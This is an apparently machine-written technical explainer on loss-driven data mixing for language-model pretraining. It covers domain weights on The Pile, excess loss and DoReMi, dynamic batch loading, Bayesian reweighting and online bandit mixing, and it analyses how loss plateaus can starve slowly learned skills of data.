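# Loss-driven data mixing for language models and its effect on slowly learned skills

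## Training mixtures, per-domain loss and plateaus

A large language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. The text comes from sources such as web pages, books, scientific articles, computer code and encyclopaedias. Developers must decide how much of each source to use, a task called data mixing. For a long time they relied on intuition or trial and error. Since about 2023, researchers have published methods that set the amounts automatically, many of them using the model's prediction error on each source.

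Loss-driven mixing methods are hard to judge when the loss on a source stops falling, because some skills appear only after a long stretch of training in which the loss hardly moves. During that stretch, a method that favors sources with falling loss will give less text to a source that may need more, while a method that favors sources with high loss will do the opposite. The difference could matter for small, special-purpose sources, such as examples of refusing harmful requests.

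### Domains and mixtures

A domain is a named group of training data, and its weight is the share of training samples that come from it. The weights of all domains add up to 1 and together form the mixture. Developers usually define domains by the origin of the data, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024), so that Wikipedia is one domain and code from GitHub another. To draw a sample, the training program picks a domain at random according to the weights, then picks an example from that domain uniformly at random. The weight therefore does not distinguish between easy and hard examples inside a domain.

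*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 domains, and it has become a common test bed for mixing methods. The domains include filtered web pages (Pile-CC), biomedical articles, court opinions, patents, film subtitles, chat logs, philosophy papers (PhilPapers) and emails from the company Enron. Gao and colleagues repeated text they considered better to raise its share, so one full pass over The Pile contains Wikipedia three times and the web pages once. The table gives some of the resulting default weights. Its last column gives weights from *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023), which were calculated by cutting the same collection into examples of up to 1,024 tokens and counting examples instead of bytes.

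| Domain | Raw size | Passes | Weight by bytes | Weight by examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC | 227.12 GiB | 1 | 18.11% | 11.21% |
| PubMed Central | 90.27 GiB | 2 | 14.40% | 10.71% |
| Books3 | 100.96 GiB | 1.5 | 12.07% | 6.76% |
| GitHub | 95.16 GiB | 1 | 7.59% | 4.27% |
| Wikipedia | 6.38 GiB | 3 | 1.53% | 9.19% |
| PhilPapers | 2.38 GiB | 2 | 0.38% | 0.27% |

Wikipedia's weight is six times larger under one way of counting than under the other. Its documents average about 1 KiB, and a short document probably counts as a whole example. Published weights for the same domain are comparable only if they use the same unit.

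The weights matter because the training budget is fixed. In a run of 100 billion tokens, a weight of 0.38% gives PhilPapers 380 million tokens, and raising it to 1% takes 620 million tokens from the other 21 domains. Gao and colleagues showed that the composition of the text can matter a lot even when the amount is the same. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models of identical design on about 40 GB of text each and measured prediction error in bits per byte (lower is better). On philosophy papers, the model trained on The Pile scored 1.13 and the one trained on CC-100, a filtered web collection, scored 1.43. The scores were 0.56 and 1.65 on code, and they were close on web pages, at 1.00 and 1.09. These differences reflect both the weights and the filter behind CC-100, which had removed text unlike Wikipedia.

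Two simple baselines are natural weights, which are proportional to each domain's token count, and uniform weights, which are the same for every domain. On The Pile, uniform weights would give each domain about 4.5%, twelve times the default share of PhilPapers. Developers of multilingual models often choose weights between these two by "temperature" sampling, which raises each natural share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 100%. With T = 2, shares of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%.

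*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into static and dynamic mixing. Static mixing fixes the mixture before training. Dynamic mixing changes the mixture weights while the model trains, for instance in response to its losses. The distinction is not sharp, because a static mixture may come from a preliminary run on a small model in which the mixture weights changed at every step.

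### Loss, excess loss and the models that supply them

At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The cross-entropy loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.25 costs 1.39. For a text x of n tokens, the loss is the average

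ℓ(x) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all positions t. The average over text from one domain is the per-domain loss, and the average over text held back from training is the validation loss. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.39 is a perplexity of 4, the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

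Part of the loss, called the irreducible loss, remains however much data a model is trained on. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin. Once a model predicts heads with 50% probability, more data cannot improve the prediction, so the loss stays at 0.69. Ordinary text contains many words that are unpredictable in the same way. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compares two openings about a Swedish lake. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", the next word is nearly certain to anyone who knows the fact, but "Vänern is" has many good continuations even for someone who knows about the lake.

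Raw losses are not comparable across domains because some domains are more predictable than others. The largest GPT-3 model had a loss of 0.53 bits per byte on patent texts and 2.02 on generated mathematics problems, but Gao and colleagues warn against using such a gap to judge how well the model does on each domain.

One way around this is to use a reference model, a separately trained model whose loss on a domain serves as the standard of what can be learned there. The excess loss is the current model's loss minus the reference model's loss on the same text. If the current model has a loss of 3.0 and the reference model 2.4, the excess loss is 0.6, and the reference model shows that at least this much improvement is possible. If both have a loss of 3.0, the excess loss is zero. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, used the same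 subtraction to pick individual examples, mostly labelled images. They trained a small model on held-out data and used its loss on each example to estimate the irreducible part of the loss. The estimate is rough because their small model was deliberately weak, and the difference could even be negative.

A proxy model is a small model that developers train in place of a large one so that they can choose a data mixture with less compute. Xie and colleagues used a proxy model of 280 million parameters to set the mixture weights for a model of 8 billion.

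### Choosing the weights as a two-level problem

Chen and colleagues write the ideal choice of a mixture as one optimisation inside another. Let w be the vector of domain weights, Lᵢ the training loss on domain i, and θ the parameters of the model:

- inner level: θ(w) = the θ that minimises Σ wᵢ Lᵢ(θ)
- outer level: w* = the w that minimises the validation loss of θ(w)

The inner level is ordinary training on a given mixture. The outer level compares models trained on different mixtures and keeps the mixture that gives the lowest validation loss.

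Nobody can optimize the mixture directly for a large model, because testing each candidate takes a full training run. The Pile has 22 domains, so 21 weights can vary freely, and trying only two values for each would take more than two million runs. Albalak and colleagues report that the developers of Gopher, a large model from 2021, compared seven mixtures. Computing an exact gradient for the mixture weights is also impractical, because it would require tracking their influence on the model's parameters through every training step. All practical methods therefore substitute a small model for the large one, a forecast for the finished run, or the model's current state for its final state.

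Plateaus become a problem when a method sets the mixture using the current loss instead of the loss at the end of training, because the current loss doesn't show whether a skill will appear later. The exact two-level problem compares finished models, so a skill that appears late still counts, provided that it shows up in the validation loss. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* that the loss is itself a surrogate for the task performance developers want.

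### Three reasons for a flat loss

The loss on a domain may stop falling because the model has already learned what it can from the domain, or because the rest is noise and only irreducible loss remains. It may also stop because the model has not yet begun to learn a skill that is in the data. In that case, the flat stretch is a plateau and the loss may fall later.

Direct evidence for plateaus comes from following single tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and recorded its loss on the same validation tokens throughout. The average loss fell smoothly. The loss on a typical token did not: it stayed high, dropped within a short interval and then stayed low. They describe this path with an S-shaped curve,

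ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_post + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where ℓ_post is the final level, Δ the size of the drop, λ its steepness and τ the moment at which it is half complete. The average is smooth because tokens have very different values of τ, many early and fewer and fewer late. In repeated runs the same token dropped at about the same time, which suggests that the length of the wait depends on the text more than on chance.

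A per-domain loss is an average over tokens, so it can completely hide a plateau in one skill. If a skill affects 2% of a domain's tokens and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 2.0, the domain's loss falls by only 0.04. Before that drop, the domain may look fully learned, or its loss may still be falling for unrelated reasons.

The loss on individual tokens often stays flat during training. *Rho-1* (Lin, Gou et al., 2024) continued training a model with about 1 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text and tracked the loss on about 320,000 validation tokens. The loss stayed low on 51% of them, fell on 26%, rose on 12% and stayed high on 11%. Lin and colleagues think the last group is probably mostly noise, and many of the tokens they inspected looked noisy. But that group would also include any validation token whose loss would have dropped only after 20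 billion training tokens.

Whether data counts as noise also depends on the model. An earlier workshop paper, *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021), counts a label as noisy if the chosen class of model could not predict it even with unlimited training data. A larger model may be able to predict the same label. Wang and colleagues compared 60 models of roughly 0.4 to 6 billion parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens, and found the same sudden drops. Some tokens have a high loss in models up to a certain size and a low loss in larger ones. A small proxy model may therefore be unable to learn a skill that the large model could learn from the same data, even though the proxy sets the large model's mixture.

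Three invented loss curves show the difficulty. The model learns domain A early, domain B is mostly noise, and domain C contains a skill that the model acquires around step 60,000.

| Training step | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: already learned | 1.20 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B: noise | 3.40 | 3.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
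| C: skill not yet begun | 3.40 | 3.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.20 | 1.40 |

At step 40,000, B and C have the same loss, slope and history, so any rule that uses only these numbers must treat them the same way. It will either waste samples on B or give C too few. Domain A can be distinguished by its low loss, although a low average does not rule out a small unlearned part.

Information from outside the loss curve can help separate missing knowledge from noise. Ahdritz and colleagues compared a small model's next-token predictions with a larger model's. They attributed the small model's uncertainty to missing knowledge where the larger model's predictions were confident, and to something like noise where both models' predictions were uncertain. Simple classifiers trained on the small model's internal activations could predict quite accurately where the larger model would be confident, so a model's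 activations may contain clues that its loss does not show. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the larger model also has knowledge gaps, which their method counts as noise.

A reference model has the same limit. If it was trained past the drop in domain C, its loss there is 1.40, so the excess loss at step 40,000 is 1.60 for C and zero for B. If its training ended on the plateau, the excess loss is zero for both. Xie and colleagues say that a low excess loss may mean the text is very random or very easy. It may also mean that the reference model never learned the skill.

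### Four signals

Methods of automatic mixing draw on four kinds of signal. The table sets out what each would show for domain C at step 40,000.

| Signal | What it measures | Domain C on its plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | The current model's loss on the domain | 3.00, a high value |
| Excess loss | The current loss minus the reference model's loss | 1.60 or 0, depending on the reference model |
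| Learning speed | The recent fall in loss per step or per sample | 0 |
| Small trial runs | The final loss of small models trained on different mixtures | A benefit only if the small models get past the plateau |

DoReMi uses excess loss, online data mixing uses raw loss, and adaptive data optimization (ADO) uses an estimate of learning speed. Other methods fit a formula to the results of trial runs and use it to predict the best mixture.

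When a domain is on a plateau, its weight depends on the other domains as well as its own signal, because the weights must add up to 1. If weights rise in proportion to raw loss, domain C gains share because other domains' losses fall while its own stays flat, and the noisy domain B gains just as much. If weights rise with learning speed, B and C both lose share to any domain that is still improving, and C may lose the samples that would have ended its plateau.

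## Excess loss against a reference model

DoReMi (Domain Reweighting with Minimax Optimization) is the best-known method that sets domain weights by excess loss. It trains a small proxy model and gives more weight to the domains where the proxy's loss exceeds a reference model's by the most. A domain where the proxy's loss has plateaued can gain or lose weight, depending on whether the reference model got past the plateau.

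### How DoReMi works

Xie and colleagues first trained a reference model of 280 million parameters on The Pile with its default weights, for 200,000 steps of 512 examples each. They then trained a proxy model of the same size, recalculating the domain weights at every step from its excess losses over the reference model. They averaged the weights over the whole run, resampled The Pile in those proportions and trained a model of 8 billion parameters on the resampled data. Training the two small models took 8% as much compute as training the large one.

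The proxy's training is a minimax problem:

minimize over θ the maximum over w of Σ wᵢ · Eᵢ(θ),

where θ now stands for the proxy's parameters and Eᵢ(θ) for its average excess loss on domain i. For any given proxy, the maximum puts all the weight on the domain with the largest excess loss. Training then tries to bring that loss down.

The reference model is needed because raw loss would give most of the weight to the noisiest text. Xie and colleagues tested this with 280-million-parameter models. Under The Pile's default weights, the average loss across domains was 2.32. Weights chosen by excess loss lowered it to 2.13, while weights chosen by the proxy's raw loss raised it to 2.62. Favoring the domains that were easiest for the reference model raised it to 4.18.

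DoReMi's optimizer comes from research on classifiers that do well on average but fail on rare groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) used group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, and raised worst-group accuracy on bird photographs from 63.7% to 91.4%. Oren and others had already used a similar method for language models, with a reference model that predicts each token from the one before it. Both groups wanted to train a robust model, whereas DoReMi keeps the domain weights and discards the proxy model.

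Each step of the proxy's training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch in which every domain is equally likely, whatever its current weight.
2. For each token, subtract the reference model's loss from the proxy's loss. Replace negative results with zero, because the optimizer needs non-negative values. Average the results over each domain's tokens to get Eᵢ.
3. Multiply each domain's weight by exp(η · Eᵢ), where the step size η is 1.
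4. Rescale the weights so that they sum to 1, then smooth them: multiply each by 1 − c and add c/k, where k is the number of domains and c = 0.001.
5. Update the proxy, multiplying each domain's contribution to the training objective by its new weight.

The large model's training has no such loop. Its mixture is fixed, so DoReMi counts as a static method.

### One update in numbers

This example uses three invented domains, each with a weight of one third. The proxy has an excess loss of 0.4 on web text, 0.1 on books and 0 on mathematics. The table shows the first update, and then what would happen if the excess losses stayed the same.

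| | Web text | Books | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess loss | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Multiplier, exp(E) | 1.492 | 1.105 | 1.000 |
| Weight after 1 step | 0.415 | 0.307 | 0.278 |
| Weight after 10 steps | 0.934 | 0.048 | 0.018 |
| Weight in the long run | 0.998 | 0.0013 | 0.0010 |

The weight on mathematics ends at about 0.1%, and only smoothing keeps it from going lower. The weight on books ends at almost the same level, although the proxy model could still learn from them. Because the update compares domains with one another, a domain with positive excess loss can still lose weight if another domain's excess loss is larger.

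In practice, excess losses change during training. As the weight of web text rises, the proxy learns more from it and its loss on web text gets closer to the reference model's, so the weights of other domains can recover. Xie and colleagues found that the weights changed most early in the run. Some domains started with very high weights that fell within the first 50,000 steps, and after that the weights were fairly stable.

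The returned weights are averages over the proxy's whole run, which reduces the effect of brief drops in a domain's weight. If a domain has a weight of 10% for the first 50,000 steps and 0.1% for the remaining 150,000, its final weight is about 2.6%. A domain's final weight is very low only if its weight stays low for most of the run.

### The shared-plateau condition

If we ignore smoothing, one update multiplies the weight of domain i by exp(Eᵢ)/Z, where Z = Σ wⱼ · exp(Eⱼ). The weight falls when exp(Eᵢ) is less than Z. If excess losses are small, this is roughly when the domain's excess loss is below the weighted average for all domains.

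If one domain keeps the largest excess loss, every other domain settles near

wᵢ ≈ (c/k) / (1 − exp(−gᵢ)),

where gᵢ is the distance between its excess loss and the largest one. With 22 domains and a gap of 0.4, that is about 0.014%. The smoothing term does set a weight floor, but the floor is only 0.0045%. The large model's run covers at most about 105 billion tokens, so the floor guarantees a domain about 5 million of them.

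The next table applies the rule to a domain that contains a slowly learned skill. It uses domain C's losses from the earlier example, 3.00 on the plateau and 1.40 after the drop, and assumes that at least one other domain still has a positive excess loss.

| Reference model | Proxy model | Average excess loss | Effect on the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the plateau | On the plateau | 0 | Falls |
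| Past the plateau | On the plateau | 1.60 | Rises, unless other gaps are larger |
| On the plateau | Past the plateau | −1.60, so about 0 after clipping | Falls |
| Past the plateau | Past the plateau | 0 | Falls |

DoReMi gives little weight to the data that teaches a slowly learned skill when the reference model is stuck on the same plateau as the proxy. This follows from the update rule, but Xie and colleagues did not test it by tracking such a skill.

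When the reference model has learned the skill, a proxy that gets too little of the domain keeps a high excess loss there, so the domain's weight goes back up. This correction doesn't happen when both models are on the plateau. If the proxy begins to learn a skill that the reference model never learned, its excess loss turns negative and clipping sets most of it to zero, so the weight falls just as the data starts to help.

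Even with a good reference model, a domain containing an unlearned skill can lose weight, because excess loss is averaged over the whole domain. In the earlier example of a skill that affects 2% of a domain's tokens, a reference model that has the skill adds only 0.04 to the domain's excess loss. If excess loss averages 0.1 in other domains, the domain still loses weight. Defining a domain narrowly around the skill would strengthen the signal. Xie and colleagues also expected gains from finer domains, but warned that the worst-case objective could then put all its weight on a few extreme examples.

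### Why a small reference model is a risk

In all their experiments, Xie and colleagues gave the reference model the same size and architecture as the proxy, to keep the two models' losses on a similar scale. This makes both models more likely to get stuck on the same plateau. If a skill needs more than 280 million parameters, the excess loss stays near zero for the whole run, and the 8-billion-parameter model gets a mixture with little of the text it could have learned the skill from.

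Training time is less of a problem in the original design because all three models train for the same number of steps. Xie and colleagues suggest stopping the proxy's run early and extrapolating the weights, which would make training time more of a problem. The weights looked stable after 50,000 steps, but a skill that appears at step 120,000 could not have influenced them by then.

The reference model's own mixture also matters. Under the default weights, PhilPapers makes up 0.27% of the reference model's examples, so a skill found mainly in philosophy papers may stay on its plateau in that model for lack of data. The proxy draws 4.5% of its examples from PhilPapers, about 17 times the share, although the changing domain weights scale the effect of those examples on training. Domains that start small are therefore more exposed to the shared-plateau condition, even though DoReMi has no explicit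 preference for large domains.

Repeating the procedure could make this worse. In iterated DoReMi, the weights from one round become the reference model's mixture in the next. Xie and colleagues ran three rounds on the training data of GLaM, a Google language model, starting from uniform weights. News fell from 10% after the first round to 2% after the second, and forums fell from 16% to 4%. Those cuts seem to have been sensible, because weights that GLaM's developers had tuned on downstream tasks gave 2% to each, and the second-round mixture matched the tuned one in accuracy. But if the first round cuts a domain because of a shared plateau, the next reference model trains on even less of that domain and is even less likely to learn the skill.

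### What per-token clipping does

The proxy and reference models can have the same average loss but different losses on individual tokens. Suppose the proxy's loss minus the reference's is +0.6, −0.6, +0.2 and −0.2 on four tokens. These differences average to zero, but DoReMi clips negative differences to zero before averaging, so the excess loss is (0.6 + 0.2)/4 = 0.2.

A domain where both models have plateaued usually keeps some positive signal. The size of this signal depends on how much the losses of the two separately trained models differ on individual tokens, which has no clear link to what a larger model could learn. Noisy domains and domains that both models have learned well get the same kind of signal. Since the update only compares domains, a signal that is equal in all of them cancels out. The signal helps a plateaued domain only if the two models' losses differ more there than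 elsewhere.

Clipping by token is more useful when the reference model does have the skill. Suppose the proxy model's loss is 2.0 higher than the reference model's on the 2% of tokens that involve the skill and 0.05 lower on all the others. The plain average of these differences is about −0.01, which would hide the missing skill. Setting negative differences to zero before averaging gives 0.04.

### Results on The Pile

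In 2023, Xie and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter model trained on DoReMi's weights on five tasks, four of question answering and one of predicting the last word of a passage, with one worked example in each prompt. Its average accuracy was 26.6%, against 20.0% for a model trained on the default weights. The DoReMi model reached the other model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000.

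The mixture that produced this result was very different from the default. The table gives the weights for selected domains, along with those from a second run in which the proxy and reference models each had 1 billion parameters.

| Domain | Default | DoReMi, 280M proxy | DoReMi, 1B proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.21% | 60.57% | 11.99% |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 12.47% | 10.19% | 32.89% |
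| Wikipedia | 9.19% | 6.99% | 9.62% |
| PubMed Abstracts | 8.45% | 1.13% | 14.61% |
| PubMed Central | 10.71% | 0.46% | 1.49% |
| ArXiv | 10.52% | 0.36% | 3.84% |
| StackExchange | 9.29% | 1.53% | 4.52% |
| GitHub | 4.27% | 1.79% | 1.29% |
| DM Mathematics | 1.98% | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.42% | 5.02% | 1.59% |
| PhilPapers | 0.27% | 2.74% | 0.63% |

With the 280-million-parameter proxy, web pages from Pile-CC made up three fifths of the mixture. ArXiv's share fell by 97%, and the share of DM Mathematics, a set of generated mathematics problems, fell by 91%. The shares of some small domains increased, including PhilPapers (tenfold) and YouTube subtitles (twelvefold).

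DM Mathematics is the most plausible case of a shared plateau in this list. Even the largest GPT-3 model had a high loss on it, so a 280-million-parameter model had probably learned few of the procedures that produce the answers. This can't be confirmed from the weights, because DoReMi would also reduce the domain's weight if the small models had learned all they could from it.

Xie and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter model had a lower loss than the baseline on all 22 domains, even those whose share of samples was cut most. The loss fell from 1.64 to 1.38 on ArXiv and from 1.63 to 1.38 on DM Mathematics. They suggest that very predictable text needs few samples, and that very random text needs few because an untrained model already spreads its predictions almost evenly. The freed samples go to domains in between, and what the model learns there carries over to the rest.

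The DoReMi paper illustrates the idea with a toy problem of three domains and three possible tokens. One domain always produces the same token, one produces the tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and one produces them with equal probability. The learner starts by assuming equal probabilities, so it has nothing to learn from the third domain. DoReMi gave the domains weights of 0.39, 0.61 and 0.00 respectively, and predictions improved on all three compared with uniform weights.

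However, the toy problem has no plateau, because the learner only counts tokens and has no skill that it could learn late. A domain on a plateau fits neither half of the explanation, because its text has structure that the model has not yet learned.

The results on The Pile also don't rule out that the model got worse in some areas. When Xie and colleagues used the same size for the proxy and the final model, the loss improved on all 22 domains at 280 million parameters, but on only 15 at 510 million, 17 at 760 million and 19 at 1 billion. None of the five tasks involved mathematics or code. The average loss on a domain can also fall while the model fails to learn one skill within it. The per-domain figures call for some caution because the baseline losses are surprisingly similar, between 1.58 and 1.71 for texts as different as patents, chat logs and film subtitles.

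Xie and colleagues also suggest that the worst-case objective could improve fairness, because minimizing the average loss tends to neglect minority groups. This is reasonable for group DRO with raw losses, but less so when a reference loss is subtracted, because a group that the reference model does poorly on no longer looks like the worst case.

### Proxy size and tokenizer

A larger proxy and reference model should make shared plateaus rarer, but the larger pair produced a mixture that was hard to interpret. Compared with the smaller run, the 1-billion-parameter run moved most of the web text's weight from Pile-CC to OpenWebText2, and it gave ArXiv ten times the weight and PubMed Abstracts thirteen times. Xie and colleagues think there may be several local optima. A larger reference model that has learned more from scientific text would also explain the change for ArXiv and PubMed Abstracts,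 but not for DM Mathematics, whose weight fell further.

The larger proxy didn't produce a better final model either. Average accuracy at 8 billion parameters was 21.1% with a 70-million-parameter proxy, 22.5% with 150 million, 26.6% with 280 million and 22.4% with 1 billion. All four beat the baseline's 20.0%. The billion-parameter proxy was itself a poor model, with an average loss of 2.02, compared with 1.87 for an ordinary model of its size. Xie and colleagues suspect this is because the proxy multiplies each domain's loss by its weight, whereas the final model draws more or fewer samples from each domain according to its weight.

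Later evidence supports that suspicion. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, compared four ways of applying changing domain weights while training a small model. Validation loss was clearly lower when they sampled each batch in the chosen proportions than when they sampled evenly across domains and rescaled the losses.

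DoReMi's weights also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Xie and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and note that weights based on token counts vary with this choice. The excess loss also varies because it is averaged per token. For example, if a proxy has a total excess loss of 0.4 on a technical term, the average is 0.4 when the term is one token and 0.2 when it is split into two. Code and mathematics are probably the most sensitive, because tokenizers split them very differently. Later work on online data mixing used DoReMi weights for vocabularies of 256,000 and 50,000 tokens as separate baselines.

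A mixture that DoReMi produced for one setup is weak evidence about how much data from a domain another model needs. For a slowly learned skill, the choice of reference model matters most, and several later methods use a different one.

### Reference losses without a reference run

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Sheared LLaMA*, used excess loss to retrain models after pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller. They pruned LLaMA2-7B from 7 billion parameters to 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion, and continued training on 50 billion tokens from seven domains. Pruning had hurt performance more in some domains than in others. With the original mixture, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's loss soon fell below its target on GitHub but stayed well above it on C4, a large collection of web pages.

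Dynamic batch loading adjusts the data mixture while the final model trains, so it needs no proxy model. At regular intervals, it measures the validation loss on each domain, subtracts that domain's reference loss, and sets negative differences to zero. It then multiplies each domain's weight by the exponential of the result. This is meant to bring all domains to their reference losses at about the same time. For the smaller model, C4 rose from 15.0% of the data to 49.2%, and StackExchange fell from 2.0% to 1.0%. Liu and colleagues classify both this method and Velocitune, which compares how quickly domains approach their targets, as online forms of minimax optimization.

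The reference losses come from a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size and the amount of data. Xia and colleagues fitted one to the LLaMA2 family for each domain and used these to estimate the losses that a 1.3-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model would have if trained from scratch, since no such model exists. They also tried the 7-billion-parameter model's losses as targets. Both sets of targets worked well, but the predicted losses gave slightly better results, especially on mathematics and code.

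Taking the reference loss from models of 7 billion parameters or more changes the condition for starvation. Those models may have passed plateaus where a model of 1.3 billion is stuck. If so, the excess loss stays positive and the domain keeps or gains weight. But the small model may never reach a target that reflects a larger model's abilities, so the domain could keep taking samples with little benefit. The fitted formula is also smooth, so it may be wrong about a skill that appears suddenly at a certain size.

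In other respects, the method of Xia and colleagues offers less protection than DoReMi. It clips the average difference for the whole domain rather than the difference on each token, so its signal is zero in the earlier example, where a skill is missing on 2% of tokens and the model is slightly ahead on the rest. It also has no smoothing term, so the weight of a domain that has reached its target keeps shrinking as long as another domain is behind. The weight can recover if the domain's average loss rises back above the target, but a missing skill hidden in that average would not raise the loss that far.

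*DRPruning* (2024) also uses scaling laws for pruned models, with the predicted loss at the end of training as the reference, and it keeps the weights close to a preset mixture. The preset mixture limits how far any domain's weight can fall. The forecast is a weaker safeguard if it relies on the loss curve of the same run, because extrapolating from a long plateau will predict that the loss stays flat. The predicted final loss then equals the current loss, so the excess loss is zero.

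Another option is a specialized reference model, which Xie and colleagues suggest for future work. A model trained mainly on one domain is more likely to get past a plateau there than a model with 0.27% of its training in that domain. AutoMixAlign uses separate specialized reference models for preference data, including data on harmlessness. A specialized model of the same small size would still not help with a skill that needs a larger model.

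### Steadier weights

Two methods from 2026 address a different weakness of DoReMi, the noise in its updates. A batch of 512 examples spread over 22 domains contains only about 23 from each, so the measured excess loss fluctuates from step to step, and with a step size of 1 the domain weights fluctuate with it. Yuan and colleagues recorded large oscillations when they ran DoReMi. They argue that it must process much of the training data before the average of these weights settles.

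*Optimistic Online Learning for Data Mixture Optimization*, by Orlovic, Tonin and Cevher, replaces the latest excess losses with a linear prediction from the two most recent estimates. In optimistic Hedge, the standard version of this technique, the prediction is twice the latest value minus the one before. An excess loss that falls from 0.5 to 0.4 enters the update as 0.3, so the weights react earlier to a trend. Liu and colleagues had noted in 2025 that optimistic algorithms could solve DoReMi's minimax problem.

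Orlovic and colleagues obtained more stable and accurate mixtures with Optimistic DoReMi than with DoReMi on The Pile and on SlimPajama, another collection of training text. However, if a domain's excess loss is zero at two consecutive steps, the prediction is also zero, so on a shared plateau Optimistic DoReMi would starve the domain just as DoReMi does, perhaps more steadily.

Yuan and colleagues dropped the reference model. Their method, Bayesian domain reweighting (ByDoRe), uses a probability distribution over mixtures instead of a single set of weights. At each step, a small neural network takes the proxy's current loss on every domain as input and outputs the parameters of this distribution. The program draws a mixture from it, trains the proxy on a batch in those proportions and measures the loss on a validation set. It then adjusts the network to favor mixtures that would have lowered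 the validation loss more. A penalty for diverging from a uniform prior keeps the distribution from becoming too narrow.

This replaces the shared-plateau condition with another: a domain gains weight if training on it immediately improves the validation loss. On a plateau that improvement is close to zero, so the domain tends to get less weight than domains that help right away. The validation text matters just as much, and in these experiments it came from Pile-CC. A domain that teaches a skill rarely seen in web pages would gain little weight even after the model had learned the skill. The proxy had only 1 million parameters and trained on 0.4 billion tokens, so few late skills could appear.

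The resulting mixture was concentrated in two of the 17 Pile domains that Yuan and colleagues used. Pile-CC received 59% and Wikipedia 31%, leaving 10% for the other fifteen. The team then trained 1-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens with the mixtures from several methods and tested them on 13 benchmarks. ByDoRe averaged 48.50%, DoReMi 47.94% and the manually chosen weights 45.75%. ByDoRe's search used about 1/87 as much compute as DoReMi's.

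A model trained on Pile-CC alone scored 47.83% in the same comparison, almost as high as DoReMi and less than a point below ByDoRe. The benchmarks cover mostly common sense, reading comprehension and school science. Because a model can do that well without code, scientific papers or philosophy as separate domains, the scores are weak evidence of what happens to skills that depend on those domains.

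## Raw loss and learning speed measured during training

Unlike DoReMi, online methods adjust the domains' shares while the large model trains. They can use losses that training already produces, without a proxy or reference model. Two of the best known are Online Data Mixing (ODM), which favors domains with a high loss, and Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), which favors domains with a falling loss. When a domain's loss plateaus at a high value, ODM therefore tends to raise its share, while ADO lowers it.

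### ODM as a multi-armed bandit

A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payoffs, and each pull shows the payoff of only one machine. A good strategy is to mostly play the machines that have paid well, but keep trying the others in case they have become better.

Albalak, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training*, treat each domain as a machine. Drawing a batch from the domain is a pull, and the payoff, or reward, is the model's training loss on that batch. Each step of training goes as follows:

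1. Draw a domain at random for each of eight small batches, using the current shares. Every small batch comes from a single domain.
2. Train the model on all eight and record the loss L on each domain drawn.
3. For each of those domains, divide the loss by the domain's share w and add the result to a moving average, R. Recent losses count most, and domains not drawn keep their old average.
4. Recalculate the shares from the averages.

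The last step uses a variant of Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm. With K domains, and leaving out a one-step lag, the share of domain i is

wᵢ = (1 − K·q) · exp(q·Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·Rⱼ) + q, with q = min(1/K, √(ln K / (K·t))),

where t is the step number and q is the exploration rate. The added q guarantees every domain a minimum share, which shrinks over time. With 22 domains it is 1.2% at step 1,000 and 0.12% at step 100,000.

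Albalak and colleagues chose the loss as the reward partly because training already computes it. They also argue that perplexity measures the information the model can expect to gain from the next token, so the model can learn the most from the text with the highest loss. This holds only for text the model can learn, not for noise.

### Loss or loss reduction?

Surveys disagree about ODM's reward. Chen and colleagues write that a domain gets a higher reward if its loss has fallen more over recent steps. Liu and colleagues describe the reward as the training loss, as the ODM paper does. The confusion may come from the phrase "information gain", which sounds like a measure of progress already made.

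Because the reward is the loss itself, domain C from the earlier example gets a larger share of the training mix as other losses fall, even while its own loss is on a plateau. The noisy domain B's share also grows as other losses fall. If the reward were the reduction in loss, C would get no reward at step 40,000.

ODM is therefore fairly safe for a skill whose domain has a high loss, but it can give too little data to a skill whose domain is mostly predictable text. Code is the usual example, because much of it consists of brackets, indentation and repeated names. Its average loss is low even if the model cannot yet follow what a program does, since the few tokens that depend on that skill barely raise the average.

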